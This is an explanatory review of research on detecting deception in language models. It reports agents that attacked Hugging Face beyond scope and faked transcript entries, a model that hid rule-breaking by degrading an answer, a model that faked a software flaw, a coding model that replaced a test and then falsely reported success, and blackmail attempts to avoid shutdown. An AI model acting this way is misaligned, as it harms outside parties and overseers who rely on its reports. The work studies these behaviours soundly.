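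Developers could instead train a model to hold a known belief and then to lie about it. They can instill the belief by training the model on documents that treat an invented claim as true, as in the hidden-objective audit. They still have to check whether the model believes the claim, using the same methods as for any other belief. Slocum and colleagues found that training on such documents sometimes fails to instill the belief, especially when the claim is implausible.

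If the developers also train the model to conceal the belief, they can no longer check for it by asking the model. Smith and colleagues suggest using beliefs that affect more than what the model asserts. For example, a model that believes the user is a woman may write to her differently even if it won't reveal the belief.

Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about studying models in realistic tasks, where a model's actions may contradict what it says. But realistic tasks allow more explanations for a model's behavior. If a coding model replaced a failing test and then claimed that every test passed, it might have misread its instructions, or learned in training that replacing tests earns a reward. They think it quite possible that 2025 models did not deceive strategically in such settings at all.

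Some researchers try to detect any statement that a model believes to be false, whether or not the model intends to deceive. Examples of such statements are easier to produce than examples of deliberate deception, and a good detector would also catch many lies. But the detector would still have to identify what the model believes, and someone would have to decide whether dialogue in a story counts as false.

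### Why did OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face?

An incident in July 2026 produced a large amount of evidence about agents in a realistic setting. While OpenAI was testing agents on hacking exercises, about 1,200 that it had meant to isolate from one another began communicating on a shared message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

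In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged that the agents seemed motivated mainly by a wish to understand the scorer, the program that graded the exercises, rather than to steal answers. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt was on a contract from Redwood Research.

They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. To study motives, they took 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and had an AI model tag the reasons each one gave. An agent could have several tags:

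| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to hack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two reasons are nearly tied, but when the AI model chose one primary motive for each agent, it chose interest in the scorer for about 60 per cent and interest in solutions or other agents' records for about 30 per cent. Wijk and colleagues think these motives were often hard to separate, because an agent might have wanted the records for what they revealed about the scorer.

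The agents' beliefs make the scorer explanation more convincing. Many had concluded that their exercise was impossible, and the group had already worked out how to generate the secret text that counted as proof of success. But they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any text they had obtained in the wrong way. Given that belief, information about the scorer would have been far more useful to them than an answer key. OpenAI had not set the scorer to make this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the text they knew how to generate. Their effort to get past a check that didn't exist is difficult to explain unless they believed it did.

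The wish to pass an exercise doesn't explain all of the agents' behavior. Some risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the others, and wrote that this would help their "peers". Many joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help them. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so some may have joined from a learned habit of cooperating. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate this because it was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.

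Their evidence also depends heavily on the agents' written reasoning and on tags that an AI model assigned after reading it, which they did not have time to check carefully. That model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two involved in the attack, and elsewhere in the investigation it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. About 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had faked, though the known cases were small tests. These fakes affected the record of what agents did, and the agents showed little interest in altering the record of their reasoning, so the fakes are a smaller problem for claims about motive than for a timeline of the attack.

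The agents' reasoning was often frank. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. This is good evidence that the agent recognised a limit and chose to ignore it. It is less clear whether the agents also meant to deceive people. Scans of the transcripts found frequent reasoning about getting past automated checks, but only rare and weak reasoning about avoiding detection by humans.

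### Concealment features in a system card

A developer can look inside a model for evidence that doesn't appear in its written reasoning. Anthropic did this in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's abilities, tests and risks. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a guide to the card, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. The autoencoder's features included ones labelled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic then used gradients to estimate which features most influenced what the model did.

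It also used features to search training transcripts. *Section 4b*, another summary, describes a program that flagged transcripts with feature activations in the 99th percentile, grouped similar ones and filtered them for worrying behaviour. A percentile threshold will flag some transcripts even if a model never deceives anyone, because something is always in the top 1 per cent. The flags therefore help choose which transcripts to read, but evidence against the model has to come from what it did.

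In a few episodes, early versions of Mythos Preview seemed to break a rule and then hide it. In one, the model obtained an exact answer by a prohibited method, then tried to make the answer look less accurate. The blogger kenhuangus says such cases made up less than 0.001 per cent of interactions, and quotes the card as reporting that features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active alongside the relevant reasoning. *Section 4a* goes further, concluding that the model "was aware its actions were deceptive".

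That conclusion may be right, but the deliberately less accurate answer is better evidence for it than the features are. Such an answer is close to the poker player's bluff, because it is useful only if someone would find a perfect answer suspicious. If the model was also writing about how to avoid suspicion, a feature for that subject might be active simply because of the text. The features would be more valuable if the model had written nothing about its plan.

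### Reading what a model has not written

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) try to read a model's unwritten thoughts with a method called the Jacobian lens. The lens uses gradients to estimate how each activation affects the chance that the model will produce a particular word, next or later in the text. The researchers average these effects over 1,000 prompts to capture what an activation generally disposes the model to say. The lens then uses the averages to score words and lists those with the highest scores. For example, if raising one unit by 1 adds 2 to the score for "fake" on average, and raising another by 1 subtracts 1, then activations of 3 and 1 give "fake" a score of 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5.

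The researchers applied the lens to transcripts from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a flaw in some software, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed its plan and "fake" as it wrote that it would add the flaw, before its own text had mentioned deception. This suggests that the model registered what it was doing. It doesn't show an intention to mislead, because "fake" might also appear if a model openly added a fake flaw at a user's request. The model's plan to present the flaw as real is stronger evidence of intent.

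In another case, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the role of an assistant that reads a company's emails. The emails show that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions in the model's activations for about 30 words connected with tests and fiction. The share of runs in which the model's reasoning described the scenario as a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 runs.

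This intervention provides some of the best evidence that a belief inside a language model affects its behaviour. The model's belief that the situation was artificial apparently helped keep it from blackmailing anyone, though it still refused in 93 per cent of the altered runs, often for ethical reasons. But the removed words included "experiment" and "benchmark", which have other uses, so the intervention may have affected more than one belief.

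The lens might also help with the role-play problem. When Sonnet 4.5 played a character, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly at the start of its reply, but not when the system prompt identified it as Claude. If researchers had a similar lens for Gemini, they could look for such words when it lies to the President and when it claims to be Qwen. Finding them only in the first case would support Smith and colleagues' view of the two cases.

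Researchers could check the lens on two models because they had deliberately trained misbehaviour into them and knew what it was. In the model from the hidden-objective audit, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" even when the user asked for 17 times 23. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the objective. The second model was first trained on documents about cheating on coding tasks, then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick".

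These words appeared after the second model read the documents but before reinforcement learning, and became more frequent afterwards. At least some of the signal may therefore have reflected what the model had read about rather than a goal it had acquired. The same could be true of "reward" and "bias" in the first model, which had also been trained on documents about its supposed objective.

Gurnee and colleagues call the lens an imperfect tool. It can show only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and they don't claim that it would reveal all deceptive reasoning. A model that had practised a deception often enough might carry it out automatically, with no trace in the lens.

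| Claim | What researchers observed | What they changed | What they inferred | A further test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer | Messages, actions and written reasoning | Nothing; the main model was no longer available | The reasons agents wrote were their real ones | Tell similar agents that the scorer ignores transcripts, and see whether they still join |
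| Mythos Preview meant to hide its rule-breaking | Cover-ups, with concealment features active | Gradients only estimated the effect of small changes | The features reflected an aim, not just a subject | Suppress the features and see whether the cover-ups stop |
| Opus 4.6 meant to pass off a fake flaw as real | Its plan, and "fake" in the lens | Nothing in this case | It knew the flaw was fake and wanted others to believe in it | Ask it to add a fake flaw openly, and compare the words |
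| Sonnet 4.5 held back partly because it thought it was in a test | Words in the lens, and blackmail rates | Directions for about 30 words | Those directions carried the belief | Remove directions for the same number of unrelated words |
| The lens can reveal an implanted objective | "Reward" and "bias" on ordinary prompts | The model's training | The words came from the objective | Train a model on the same documents without rewarding the behaviour |
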